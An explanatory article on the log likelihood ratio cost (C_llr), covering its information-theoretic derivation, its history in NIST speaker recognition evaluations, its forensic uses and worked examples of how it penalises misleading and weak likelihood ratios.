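# The log likelihood ratio cost (C_llr): how it scores the correctness and the strength of evidence

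## Likelihood ratios and the problem of grading them

The log likelihood ratio cost, written C_llr, measures how well a method weighs evidence between two competing hypotheses. It applies to methods that output a likelihood ratio, a number that expresses how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. Testers run the method on many cases whose answers they know, and C_llr condenses the results into one figure. Lower values are better, with 0 for a perfect method and 1 for a method whose output carries no information. Niko Brümmer, an engineer in speaker recognition (the field that builds software to tell voices apart), introduced C_llr in 2004. Forensic scientists now use it for voices, faces, glass, paint and other evidence.

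### The likelihood ratio

Suppose the police hold a recording of a threatening phone call and a recorded interview with a suspect. Either the same person speaks in both (hypothesis H1) or two different people do (H2). An examiner, or a program, compares the recordings and finds that they resemble each other to a certain degree. To know what that resemblance is worth, one has to ask how probable it would be if one person had made both recordings, bearing in mind that nobody sounds quite the same twice, and how probable it would be if two people had made them. The likelihood ratio (LR) divides one probability by the other:

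LR = (probability of the evidence if H1 is true) / (probability of the evidence if H2 is true)

If a resemblance of this degree occurs in 8% of same-speaker pairs and 0.4% of different-speaker pairs, the LR is 8 / 0.4 = 20. The denominator matters as much as the numerator, so two recordings can match closely and still yield a modest LR if the voice is ordinary and many other people would match it too. Ramos-Castro, Gonzalez-Rodriguez and Ortega-Garcia (2006), in *Likelihood Ratio Calibration in a Transparent and Testable Forensic Speaker Recognition Framework*, call the two parts similarity and typicality. They make the forensic scientist responsible for choosing the population used to judge how typical the voice is.

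An LR above 1 favours H1, an LR below 1 favours H2, and an LR of 1 favours neither. This scale is lopsided because every LR that favours H2 lies between 0 and 1. Taking the logarithm makes the scale symmetric around 0. In base 2, an LR of 20 becomes about 4.3, an LR of 1/20 becomes about −4.3, and an LR of 1 becomes 0.

An LR of 20 does not mean that H1 is 20 times as probable as H2. That depends also on the prior odds, the odds of H1 against H2 before anyone looked at this evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, has a simple form in terms of odds:

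posterior odds = LR × prior odds

If 100 people could have made the call and nothing yet singles out the suspect, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by the recordings' LR of 20 gives posterior odds of 20 to 99, so the probability that the suspect made the call is 20/119, or about 17%. If other evidence had already made the odds even, the same LR would give posterior odds of 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log LR is the amount by which the evidence shifts the log odds, whatever the prior odds were.

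### Why the prior odds stay with the user

Brümmer (2010), in *Measuring, refining and calibrating speaker and language information extracted from speech*, lists five things a program might return for a pair of recordings: a flat statement that the speakers are or are not the same, an accept-or-reject decision, a score, a probability, or an LR. He dismisses the flat statement because users treat every mistake as a bug. A decision is better founded because the program can weigh the cost of each kind of mistake, but somebody must fix those costs and the prior odds inside the software, where the user cannot see them. A score (higher meaning "more like the same speaker") leaves the decision to the user, who needs some experience with the program to know where to draw the line. A well-calibrated probability can be used without that experience, but it still incorporates a prior.

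Priors vary widely between uses. At an access-control gate, most people are who they claim to be, so the prior for "same speaker" is high. In a search through a large database, it may be tiny. A program that reports an LR can serve both uses, because each user multiplies the LR by the prior odds for their own case.

In a criminal case there is also a legal reason. The examiner knows about the recordings, while the court hears about the alibi and the phone records and must decide how much they count. Ramos-Castro and colleagues therefore assign the LR to the scientist, and the prior odds and the costs of a wrong verdict to the court. In their view, an expert who declares a positive identification usurps the judge's role.

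This works only if the LRs are the right size. If a program reports an LR of 20 when the evidence supports only 2, anyone who multiplies their prior odds by it will get posterior odds that are ten times too high.

### Truth comes only as yes or no

The size of an LR is hard to check, even when the truth becomes known. Suppose the suspect confesses, so that H1 was true. An LR of 20 supported the right hypothesis, but so would an LR of 3 or 5,000. If the caller turned out to be somebody else, that would not show that 20 was wrong either. On the figures above, 0.4% of different-speaker pairs show this degree of resemblance, and 20 is the correct LR for all of them.

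Brümmer illustrates the same difficulty with weather forecasts. An evaluator can compare a temperature forecast with the temperature measured the next day, but can compare a forecast probability of rain only with whether it rained, because nobody observes a "true" probability. He doubts that one exists. Any probability for a hypothesis given the data depends on someone's model of the data, so an evaluator who built a reference model would only be comparing one recogniser with another.

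A long run of forecasts can reveal an error of scale that a single forecast normally would not. In a second example of Brümmer's, one source predicts a maximum of 40 degrees and another predicts 10. The day barely reaches 5 °C, so the second source looks better at first. After several days it becomes clear that the first source has been using Fahrenheit. Since 40 °F is about 4.5 °C, its forecast was the more accurate of the two.

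Testing a method that reports likelihood ratios requires many comparisons with known answers (called trials in speaker recognition). Casework rarely supplies them, because the truth tends to stay in dispute. In *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) note that test material should ideally resemble casework but that such material is often scarce, which is a problem for any measure that relies on test results.

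### From counting errors to scoring rules

When the true hypothesis is known for each LR, the LRs can be graded by counting the misleading ones. An LR is misleading if it supports the false hypothesis, meaning it is above 1 when H2 is true or below 1 when H1 is true. The share of misleading LRs is easy to compute and explain, but it ignores the strength of the evidence, which is what an LR adds to a yes-or-no answer.

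Suppose two methods are tested on 100 different-speaker pairs, and both give a misleading LR in the same five pairs, so each has an error rate of 5%. In those five pairs, the LRs from method A are all 2, and those from method B are all 1,000. For a user with prior odds of 1 to 100, method A raises the probability of "same speaker" from about 1% to about 2%. Method B raises it to about 91%, and the user may well act on that. A count of errors treats the two methods as equal. It also ignores the strength of correct answers, since an LR of 2 and an LR of 1,000 in favour of the truth each count as one correct answer.

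A scoring rule is a formula that takes a stated probability and the actual outcome, and returns a penalty that depends on the size of that probability. Many formulas would do this, but some have bad side effects. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% but may report any figure. The table gives the average penalty this forecaster should expect under three rules.

| Reported chance of rain | Distance from the outcome | Squared distance | Error count (above 50% counts as "rain") |
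| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

(The outcome is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The 0.42, for example, is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7.)

If the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes that rain is 70% likely does best by announcing that it is certain. With squared distance, the expected penalty is lowest only at 70%, the honest report. A rule is strictly proper if, whatever the forecaster believes, the expected penalty is lowest only when the forecaster reports those beliefs. Under the error count, the honest report does as well as any other, but so does every exaggeration up to 100%. Brümmer calls rules of this kind proper but non-strict, and he ties them to uses that need a hard decision. He prefers strict rules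 for grading the probabilities themselves.

Scoring rules grade probabilities, and an LR is not a probability. To grade an LR, the evaluator picks prior odds and applies Bayes' rule, as a user would, then scores the resulting probability. C_llr uses even prior odds and a logarithmic penalty, which makes it strictly proper. Van Lierop and colleagues count this among its advantages for forensic work because it gives practitioners an incentive to report truthful LRs.

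A method can be penalized for poor discrimination or poor calibration. Discrimination is how well its LRs rank the comparisons in which H1 is true above those in which H2 is true. Calibration is whether the LRs are the right size, neither overstating nor understating the evidence. The forecaster with the Fahrenheit thermometer had fairly good information but poor calibration.

### From speaker recognition to forensic science

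Brümmer developed the measure with the speaker recognition evaluations of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in mind. In these evaluations, held since 1996, laboratories process a common set of recordings and submit the results for scoring. In its plan for the 1999 round, NIST made the formal measure a detection cost, a weighted sum of the rates of missed speakers and false alarms. Systems had to output "true" or "false" on each trial. NIST (2006) justified this requirement in a later plan, arguing that any working detector needs a decision threshold and that finding a good one is a hard research problem in itself. The drawback is that the weights describe a single application. Good decisions under one set of costs and one prior are weak evidence that the system would work well for a user with different costs or a different prior.

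Brümmer proposed scoring rules as the remedy in a 2004 conference paper. He and his doctoral supervisor, Johan du Preez, gave a full account in a 2006 journal article, "Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection". David van Leeuwen and Brümmer published a tutorial chapter in 2007.

NIST adopted C_llr quickly, but only as a secondary measure. The 2006 plan already contains it as "a further type of scoring", for laboratories willing to declare that their scores were LRs. It was announced at a workshop that year that C_llr would be the primary measure in future, but NIST (2008) and NIST (2010) kept the detection cost on hard decisions as the primary measure and C_llr as the extra. Brümmer's 2010 thesis accordingly describes it as an "alternative evaluation criterion". NIST (2012) made a larger change by requiring every system to output the logarithm of the LR and dropping the hard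 decisions, on the grounds that the costs and the prior determine the right threshold for the LR. The primary measure was still a detection cost, now computed by applying that threshold to the submitted LRs. C_llr appears under the heading "Alternative Metric" in the plan by NIST (2016). The 2024 round is the latest in the series, according to *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* by Singer, Greenberg and colleagues (2026). For that round, NIST (2024) again required log LRs but defined only detection costs in its section on performance measurement.

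C_llr was better suited to forensic science, where no single set of costs and priors could represent all cases. The timing also helped, because US federal courts were applying the Daubert rules, under which judges ask, among other things, whether a scientific technique has a known error rate. A mistaken fingerprint identification after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004 had also shaken confidence in a discipline that many people had thought free of error. Ramos-Castro and colleagues cite both the rules and the mistake in arguing that forensic speaker recognition needed open testing. They propose C_llr as a way to present the results in court, partly because it does not depend on the priors and costs of any particular case.

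The first of those three, Daniel Ramos, did the most to develop the measure further. He spent three months of 2006 working with Brümmer in Stellenbosch, and his *Forensic Evaluation of the Evidence Using Automatic Speaker Recognition Systems* (Ramos, 2007) extended the information-theoretic approach from speech to glass and paint. Phoneticians working in a more traditional style also adopted C_llr. Morrison and Kinoshita used it to compare several ways of describing how the vowel /o/ changes as it is spoken in Australian English. Some of their LRs had strongly supported the wrong hypothesis, and a calibration procedure borrowed from automatic speaker recognition improved some of those results.

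## The formula and its derivation from information theory

The logarithmic penalty in C_llr measures how surprising the truth is to a user who started from even prior odds and believed the LR. This measure of surprise comes from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

### Surprise, entropy and cross-entropy

If someone gives an event probability p and the event happens, their surprise is −log2 p, measured in bits. An event with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, and a certain event carries none. As p approaches 0, the surprise grows without limit. The probabilities of independent events multiply, and the logarithm is used because it turns that product into a sum, so the surprises add. For example, the result of two fair coin tosses has probability 1/4 and carries two bits of surprise, twice as much as the result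 of one toss.

Surprise depends on what a person believed beforehand. Brümmer gives the example of a hypothetical proof that P equals NP, which would mean that every puzzle whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The proof would carry many bits of information for a computer scientist who thought such a proof very unlikely, but only about one bit for someone who had never heard of the question and had no reason to lean either way.

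Entropy is the surprise a person should expect on average, before the outcome is known. With two possible outcomes, of probability p and 1 − p, it is

entropy = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

*Information-theoretical assessment of the performance of likelihood ratio computation methods* (Ramos, Gonzalez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) uses a coin toss to explain entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin has the highest entropy, 1 bit, while a biased coin has less and a coin with two heads has none. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries 0.15 bits of surprise and tails carries 3.32 bits. The entropy is the average of these values weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.47 bits.

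All this assumes that the person has the right probabilities. If heads comes up with probability p and the person believes it is q, their average surprise is the cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −p log2 q − (1 − p) log2(1 − q)

With the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, someone who thinks it is fair has an average surprise of 1 bit. Someone who thinks it lands heads 99% of the time averages 0.68 bits, and someone who knows the true figure averages 0.47 bits. The person who said 99% was right about which side to expect, but overconfidence raised their average surprise because each tail is very surprising at that level of belief.

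The cross-entropy is lowest when the belief q equals the true probability p. Apart from a constant factor, its derivative with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. Because this minimum is unique, the logarithmic penalty is strictly proper. An honest forecaster's expected penalty equals the entropy of his or her own beliefs. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) also sets out this link between scoring rules and entropy for forensic LRs.

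The extra surprise that comes from believing q when the truth is p has a name of its own, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = p log2(p/q) + (1 − p) log2((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit. For the person who said 99%, it is 0.21 bits, the difference between the cross-entropy of 0.68 and the entropy of 0.47. The review *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* notes that cross-entropy always equals entropy plus this divergence, for any number of outcomes.

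### From a likelihood ratio to the formula

At even prior odds, the posterior odds equal the LR. Odds of LR to 1 correspond to a probability of LR/(1 + LR) for H1 and 1/(1 + LR) for H2. The surprise when the truth comes out is minus the logarithm of whichever of these belongs to the true hypothesis:

- if H1 is true: −log2(LR/(1 + LR)) = log2(1 + 1/LR)
- if H2 is true: −log2(1/(1 + LR)) = log2(1 + LR)

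The LR of 20 for the threatening phone call receives a penalty of 0.07 bits if the speakers are the same and 4.39 bits if they are not.

The evaluator averages the surprise over all comparisons in which H1 is true, does the same for those in which H2 is true, and takes the midpoint of the two averages. With N1 comparisons of the first kind and N2 of the second, this gives

C_llr = 1/2 × [ (1/N1) Σ log2(1 + 1/LR) + (1/N2) Σ log2(1 + LR) ]

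where the left-hand sum runs over the H1-true comparisons and the right-hand sum over the H2-true ones. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) gives the formula in this form and calls it the standard metric for systems that output LRs. Speaker recognition engineers usually write it with the natural logarithm of the LR, ℓ, so that the terms become log2(1 + e^−ℓ) and log2(1 + e^ℓ). Brümmer and de Villiers (2011), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, a guide to their evaluation software, use that version. Since e^ℓ is the LR, nothing else changes.

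Here is the whole calculation for a test with only six comparisons.

| Truth | LR | Probability given to the truth | Surprise (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H1 | 15 | 15/16 | 0.09 |
| H1 | 3 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| H2 | 1/15 | 15/16 | 0.09 |
| H2 | 1/7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| H2 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| H2 | 3 | 1/4 | 2.00 |

The penalty averages 0.25 bits for the H1-true comparisons and 0.68 bits for the H2-true comparisons, so C_llr, the mean of the two, is 0.46. Most of this value comes from the last row, where the LR is misleading.

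A C_llr can also be converted back into a probability. Because C_llr averages logarithms, 2^(−C_llr) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the method assigned to the truth, with both classes weighted equally. A C_llr of 0.46 corresponds to about 72%. A C_llr of 1 corresponds to 50%, the probability that a user with even prior odds had before seeing any evidence.

### Why each class counts for half

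The factor 1/2 is the prior probability of each hypothesis at even odds. Brümmer points out that a score of this kind uses the prior twice, to turn the LR into a posterior probability and to weight each class in the average. When the same prior is used for both, the score is the average surprise in a world where H1 and H2 are equally common.

A plain average over all six comparisons in the table would be 0.53. If the tester added four more H2-true comparisons with the same four LRs, the plain average would rise to 0.59 even though the method had not changed, while C_llr would stay at 0.46.

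In speaker recognition, different-speaker pairs can vastly outnumber same-speaker pairs, because every recording can be paired with every recording of every other speaker. The number of different-speaker pairs therefore grows with the square of the number of speakers, as Brümmer and de Villiers note. Two recordings from each of 100 speakers yield 100 same-speaker pairs and 19,800 different-speaker pairs. A plain average over all pairs would depend almost entirely on the different-speaker pairs, and a laboratory that recruited more speakers would shift the balance further. Brümmer credits Doug Reynolds, another speaker recognition researcher, with the idea of weighting the classes by a chosen prior instead of by their proportions in the test set. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) calls this prior "synthetic" because it usually differs from the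 proportions in the database.

The number of comparisons still matters for reliability. With 100 same-speaker pairs, one of the two equally weighted averages in the score is based on 100 numbers, however many different-speaker pairs there are. Ramos and colleagues ask evaluators to report both counts with the result, especially when the counts differ greatly.

Even prior odds are easier to defend as a convention than as a legal principle. They treat H1 and H2 alike, and they are the point at which a user has the most to learn from the evidence. Gherardi (2023), in *Interpreting the Likelihood Ratio cost*, tentatively suggests that an unbiased court ought to start from equal probabilities for its two verdicts, so that a method tuned to even odds suits the law. This is doubtful, since a court may have good reason to start from other odds, as it would with 100 possible callers.

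### Bits and the information gained

The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. With natural logarithms, a method that always reports an LR of 1 scores 0.69. With base 2, it scores log2(1 + 1) = 1, which is also the entropy of a fair coin toss.

An uninformative method has a C_llr of 1 when there are two hypotheses. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) uses a version for K possible activities, in which an uninformative method scores log2 K, or 2 bits for four activities. The study divides its results by log2 K so that readers can interpret them like a C_llr. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) applies the same kind of normalization to any prior by dividing a classifier's cross-entropy by the entropy of the prior. A result above 1 then means the system is worse than one that ignores its input. For two hypotheses at even odds,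 the entropy of the prior is exactly 1 bit, so C_llr needs no division.

A user with even prior odds needs one bit of information to know which hypothesis is true before seeing the evidence. After receiving the LR, the user still needs C_llr bits on average. The average information gained per comparison is therefore 1 − C_llr, which was 0.54 bits for the method in the six-row table.

Ramos and colleagues interpret C_llr's more general form, which they call empirical cross-entropy and which allows any prior odds, as the mean additional information that the fact finder "still needs" after considering the evidence. If this figure is 0.6 where a method with no information would have 1, they say that the evidence has increased the information about the case by 40%. The 40% is an average over the test comparisons, so the LR in any one case may have moved the court a long way towards the truth,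 hardly at all, or in the wrong direction.

By 2013 Ramos and colleagues, two of whom had proposed showing C_llr in court seven years earlier, thought that courts could not yet interpret a C_llr value meaningfully, and that judges and lawyers would first need to understand the Bayesian approach better. The researchers still recommended the measure for checking methods in the laboratory.

The gain can be negative. If C_llr is 1.2, a user who started at even odds and believed every LR would end up, on average, 0.2 bits further from the truth than before, and would have done better to ignore the method. Evidence with correctly stated LRs never leaves a user worse off on average, so the loss comes from the method reporting LRs of the wrong size, not from the evidence itself.

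### What the evidence contains and what the method loses

Imagine a test so large that the averages have settled at their long-run values. Write f1(e) for the probability of finding evidence e when H1 is true and f2(e) for the probability when H2 is true. If the hypotheses are equally common, the overall probability of finding e is

m(e) = ½ f1(e) + ½ f2(e)

and the true posterior probability of H1, once e is known, is

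p(e) = ½ f1(e) / m(e)

The method reports an LR for e, which the user turns into the posterior q(e) = LR/(1 + LR). This equals p(e) if the LR is correct. The expected value of C_llr is the surprise at each e, weighted by how often it occurs:

expected C_llr = Σ [ ½ f1(e) × (−log2 q(e)) + ½ f2(e) × (−log2(1 − q(e))) ]

By the definition of p(e), ½ f1(e) equals m(e) p(e), and ½ f2(e) equals m(e) (1 − p(e)). Substituting gives

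expected C_llr = Σ m(e) × [ −p(e) log2 q(e) − (1 − p(e)) log2(1 − q(e)) ]

The bracket is the cross-entropy of someone who believes q(e) when the truth is p(e), and it splits into the entropy of p(e) and the divergence D(p(e)‖q(e)). (For continuous measurements, integrals replace the sums.)

The average entropy of p(e) is the uncertainty that remains for a user who has seen the evidence and knows exactly what it is worth. Since the user began with 1 bit, the evidence has removed 1 minus that amount. This reduction is the mutual information between the truth and the evidence, written I. The result is

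**expected C_llr = 1 − I + average D(p(e)‖q(e))**

The term I depends only on the evidence, so the method cannot raise it. The divergence comes from the method and is zero only if the method reports the correct LR for every e that can occur.

For example, an examiner might grade the resemblance between two recordings as high, medium or low. Same-speaker pairs receive these grades with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and different-speaker pairs with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The correct LRs are then 6, 1 and 1/6, and the mutual information is 0.29 bits. The table compares four methods that use the same grades but report different LRs.

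| Reported LRs (high, medium, low) | Average divergence | Expected C_llr | Information gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 1, 1/6 (correct) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 2.4, 1, 0.41 (square roots) | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 36, 1, 1/36 (squares) | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 216, 1, 1/216 (cubes) | 0.37 | 1.08 | −0.08 |

The method in the last row ranks the grades correctly and has the same 0.29 bits of evidence available, but it exaggerates the strength of that evidence so much that its users lose more than 0.29 bits.

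Mutual information can also be written directly in terms of f1 and f2. When H1 is true, the evidence moves its probability from ½ to p(e), and the ratio p(e)/½ equals f1(e)/m(e). The same holds for H2 and f2. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios gives

I = ½ Σ f1(e) log2(f1(e)/m(e)) + ½ Σ f2(e) log2(f2(e)/m(e))

Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, this time between whole distributions of evidence. The full expression is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between f1 and f2, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same under both hypotheses, and 1 bit if no piece of evidence could occur under both. The lowest expected C_llr that any method can achieve with a given kind of evidence is therefore 1 minus this divergence. In the example, this minimum is 0.71. Refining the LRs cannot lower it, but better evidence could, such as cleaner recordings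 or a finer grading scale.

A program seldom works on the raw recording. It reduces the sound to a set of measurements and often reduces those to a single score, so "the evidence" can mean any of the three. Gherardi splits the expected C_llr into the minimum achievable with the raw data, the information lost in reducing the data, and the divergence caused by a wrong model of the reduced data. If the examiner in the example noted only whether the resemblance was high, the correct LRs would be 6 for "high" and 0.44 for "not high". The expected C_llr would rise from 0.714 to 0.786 even though the LRs were still correct, because merging two grades loses 0.072 bits of information. Processing can never add information about the truth (the data processing inequality). Brümmer's reason for processing the data anyway is that the user needs a posterior probability, which somebody has to compute.

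C_llr is easy to compute for a real test set because it is an average of known quantities and requires no model of the evidence. The terms of the identity are harder to compute because the mutual information depends on f1 and f2, which are unknown. Brümmer considered two ways around this. The first treats the test results themselves as the distribution. If every LR in them is different, each value belongs to a single comparison and so reveals which hypothesis was true. No uncertainty seems to remain, and the whole of C_llr counts as divergence. The second sorts the LRs into bins and counts how often H1 is true in each, but the split then depends on the number of bins. Very fine bins give the same result as the first approach, while with a single bin the LRs seem to carry no information. Brümmer writes that the appeal of this split led his thesis into "an extended wild-goose chase". He settled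 on a workable substitute, which compares the method's LRs with a version of them recalibrated by the PAV algorithm.

### The same quantity in machine learning

C_llr is a form of binary cross-entropy, one of the most common training objectives in machine learning. Binary cross-entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that a classifier gave to the correct label. C_llr is the same loss, with the probabilities calculated from LRs at even prior odds and the two classes weighted equally, whatever their shares of the examples. When a test set has as many H1-true as H2-true comparisons, C_llr is the cross-entropy in bits. Even so, *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) describes C_llr as little known among machine learning researchers. *Deconstructing Cross-Entropy for Probabilistic Binary Classifiers*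 (Ramos, Franco-Pedroso and colleagues, 2018) uses the LR to separate the prior's contribution to a classifier from the data's.

Because of this connection, C_llr can be used to train a program to produce LRs as well as to grade them. Many recognition programs output only a score s, which cannot be interpreted as an LR. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can convert this score into an LR. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds is a linear function of the score, a + b × s, and chooses a and b to minimise the cross-entropy on training examples with known answers.

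To obtain an LR, the engineer gives each H1-true example the weight 1/(2 × N1) and each H2-true example the weight 1/(2 × N2). With the 100 speakers above, one same-speaker pair counts as much as 198 different-speaker pairs. Training then minimises the C_llr of the training set, up to the constant that converts natural logarithms to bits. The weights make the prior odds even, so the fitted line gives the log LR. An engineer who cares most about users with other prior odds can change the weights and add the prior log odds to the line during training.

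Brümmer and de Villiers include this procedure in their software and extend it to combine scores from several programs. The log LR becomes a constant plus a weighted sum of the scores, and logistic regression finds all the weights together. The objective is convex in the weights, so any local minimum is also a global one, and standard algorithms find the best solution reliably. Brümmer did not force the weights to be positive, and some of his good combinations gave one program a negative weight.

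Ordinary logistic regression, without class weights, can also be used to obtain the log LR. Its line gives the log odds for a population with the same proportions as the training set, so the engineer subtracts log(N1/N2) to get the log LR. If the true log LR is a linear function of the score, the weighted and unweighted methods give the same answer with enough data. Otherwise, the weights determine where the line fits well.

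Gherardi simulated such a case with a million observations, of which about one in a thousand was H1-true. The H1-true values were spread widely around 1 and the H2-true values tightly around 0, so the true log LR is a parabola, which no straight line can match. He fitted one line by minimising C_llr and another by minimising plain cross-entropy, then used each to classify new data.

| Data to classify | Errors, C_llr line | Errors, cross-entropy line | Errors, true LR |
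| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half H1-true | 16.6% | 18.5% | 14.0% |
| One in a thousand H1-true | 0.099% | 0.064% | 0.052% |

The line fitted by C_llr did better on the balanced data. On the unbalanced data it was almost useless, because answering "H2" every time would have given an error rate of about 0.1%.

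## Why wrong answers and weak evidence both cost

C_llr is an average of penalties, one for each comparison. If H1 is true, an LR costs log2(1 + 1/LR) bits.

| Reported LR | Probability given to H1, from even prior odds | Penalty if H1 is true (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.014 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1/2 | 33.3% | 1.58 |
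| 1/10 | 9.1% | 3.46 |
| 1/100 | 1.0% | 6.66 |

If H2 is true, the penalties are the same with the LRs inverted, so 1/100 costs 0.014 bits and 100 costs 6.66.

### The shape of the penalty

Strengthening an LR that already favours the truth reduces its cost only a little. Going from 1 to 10 reduces the cost by 0.86 bits, but going from 10 to 100 reduces it by only 0.12, and from 100 to 1,000 by 0.01. Even an infinite LR would reduce it by only another 0.001 bits, because the user already gives the truth a probability of 99.9%.

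The penalty on the wrong side never levels off. Once the LR is well below 1, each further tenfold step towards the false hypothesis adds about 3.3 bits, which is log2 of 10. In other words, the penalty grows in step with the log LR. The gap between the two sides has a simple exact form:

log2(1 + LR) − log2(1 + 1/LR) = log2 LR

The penalty for an LR of 2 is therefore exactly 1 bit higher when it is misleading than when it is right, and the penalty for an LR of 100 is 6.64 bits higher.

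The slope of the penalty curve explains why weak and misleading evidence are both penalized. If H1 is true, a small increase in the LR lowers the penalty at a rate of 1/(1 + LR) bits per doubling, which is also the probability that the user still gives to H2, the false hypothesis. The rate is half a bit per doubling at an LR of 1, about a hundredth of a bit at 100, and nearly a whole bit at 1/100. Weak evidence incurs a penalty because it leaves substantial probability on the false hypothesis, and misleading evidence incurs a larger one because it leaves most of the probability there.

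The logarithmic penalty changes smoothly with probability, but an error count jumps at a threshold. Morrison, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Calculation of likelihood ratios for inference of biological sex*, recommend C_llr to forensic anthropologists, who often classify a bone as male if its probability of being male exceeds 50%. Under that rule, three male bones with probabilities of 49%, 51% and 99% count as one error and two correct answers, although the first two probabilities are almost equal. The logarithmic penalties for the three bones are 1.03, 0.97 and 0.01 bits.

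Some anthropologists try to soften the jump by leaving a bone unclassified if its probability lies between 5% and 95%. At even prior odds, that range covers all LRs from 1/19 to 19. Morrison and colleagues object that LRs in this range still carry information a court could use. C_llr measures the loss. Leaving a bone unclassified is equivalent to reporting an LR of 1, for which the penalty is 1 bit. For evidence with a correct LR of 10, the average penalty is 0.44 bits, including the one time in eleven that the evidence is misleading.

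### Eight comparisons

Suppose a method gives LRs of 100, 10, 2 and 1/2 in four comparisons where H1 is true, and 1/100, 1/10, 1/2 and 2 in four where H2 is true. It favours the right hypothesis in six of the eight. The penalties in each group are 0.01, 0.14, 0.58 and 1.58 bits, so C_llr, which is their average, is 0.58. About two thirds of that comes from the misleading LRs and a quarter from the weak correct ones. The four strongest LRs account for less than a tenth.

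The next table shows what happens to the score when some of the LRs change.

| LRs | Right hypothesis favoured | C_llr |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 75% | 0.58 |
| 100 and 1/100 become a million and a millionth | 75% | 0.58 |
| The correct 2 and 1/2 become 10 and 1/10 | 75% | 0.47 |
| The misleading 1/2 becomes 1/100 | 75% | 1.21 |
| Every LR is 1.1 or 1/1.1, always on the right side | 100% | 0.93 |

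The error rate is the same in all four rows. In the second row, making the strongest LRs ten thousand times stronger changes C_llr only in the third decimal place. In the third row, strengthening the weak but correct LRs noticeably lowers C_llr. In the fourth row, a single LR goes from mildly to badly misleading, and C_llr more than doubles, which makes it worse than the C_llr of a method that always reports an LR of 1.

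The method in the last row never favours the wrong hypothesis, yet it scores much worse than the first method, which favours the wrong one a quarter of the time. The last method's LRs raise a user's probability for the correct hypothesis only from 50% to about 52%, so a user who believes them learns almost nothing. A tester who noticed that the method was always right could recalibrate its LRs and make it excellent, but C_llr scores the LRs as reported, because those are what the user receives.

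### Why the correct LR has the lowest expected cost

Inflating all of a method's LRs reduces the penalty for those that support the true hypothesis but increases it for the misleading ones. The increase outweighs the reduction as soon as the reported LR exceeds the correct one.

To prove this, let f1 and f2 again be the probabilities of finding a piece of evidence under H1 and H2. A method that reports an LR of x for this evidence adds the following amount to its expected C_llr:

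½ f1 log2(1 + 1/x) + ½ f2 log2(1 + x)

The method can choose a different x for each piece of evidence, so the total is lowest when every such amount is lowest. The derivative with respect to x is

(x f2 − f1) / (2 ln 2 × x(1 + x))

The denominator is positive for every positive x. The numerator is negative while x is below f1/f2 and positive once x is above it. The expected cost therefore falls until x reaches f1/f2 and rises from there on, so its only minimum is at

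**x = f1/f2**

This is the correct LR. A method that reports any other value for evidence that can occur has a higher expected C_llr, so strict propriety carries over from probabilities to LRs. If the evidence cannot occur under H2, f2 is zero and the cost keeps falling as x grows, so the method should report an infinite LR. Gherardi also derives the result that the LR minimises C_llr from a wider family of weighted cross-entropies.

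The proof depends on the two terms having equal weights. With weights w1 and w2, the minimum would be at (w1 × f1)/(w2 × f2). A plain average over the 100 same-speaker and 19,800 different-speaker pairs of the earlier example would therefore be lowest for a program that divided every correct LR by 198.

### What exaggeration costs

Suppose some evidence has a correct LR of 4. At even prior odds, H1 is true in four out of five comparisons that produce this evidence. The average cost of reporting an LR of x is then 0.8 × log2(1 + 1/x) + 0.2 × log2(1 + x).

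| Reported LR | Average cost (bits) | Excess over the correct report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 1.22 | 0.50 |

Reporting a likelihood ratio of 16 instead of 4 lowers the penalty by 0.23 bits in each of the four comparisons where H1 is true, or 0.94 bits in total, but raises it by 1.77 bits in the fifth, where H2 is true. The exaggeration therefore increases the total penalty. At a reported ratio of 64, users who believed the report would be worse off than if they had never seen the evidence.

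The curve is shallow near its minimum, so doubling or halving the correct LR raises the score by only about 0.05 bits, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in a small test.

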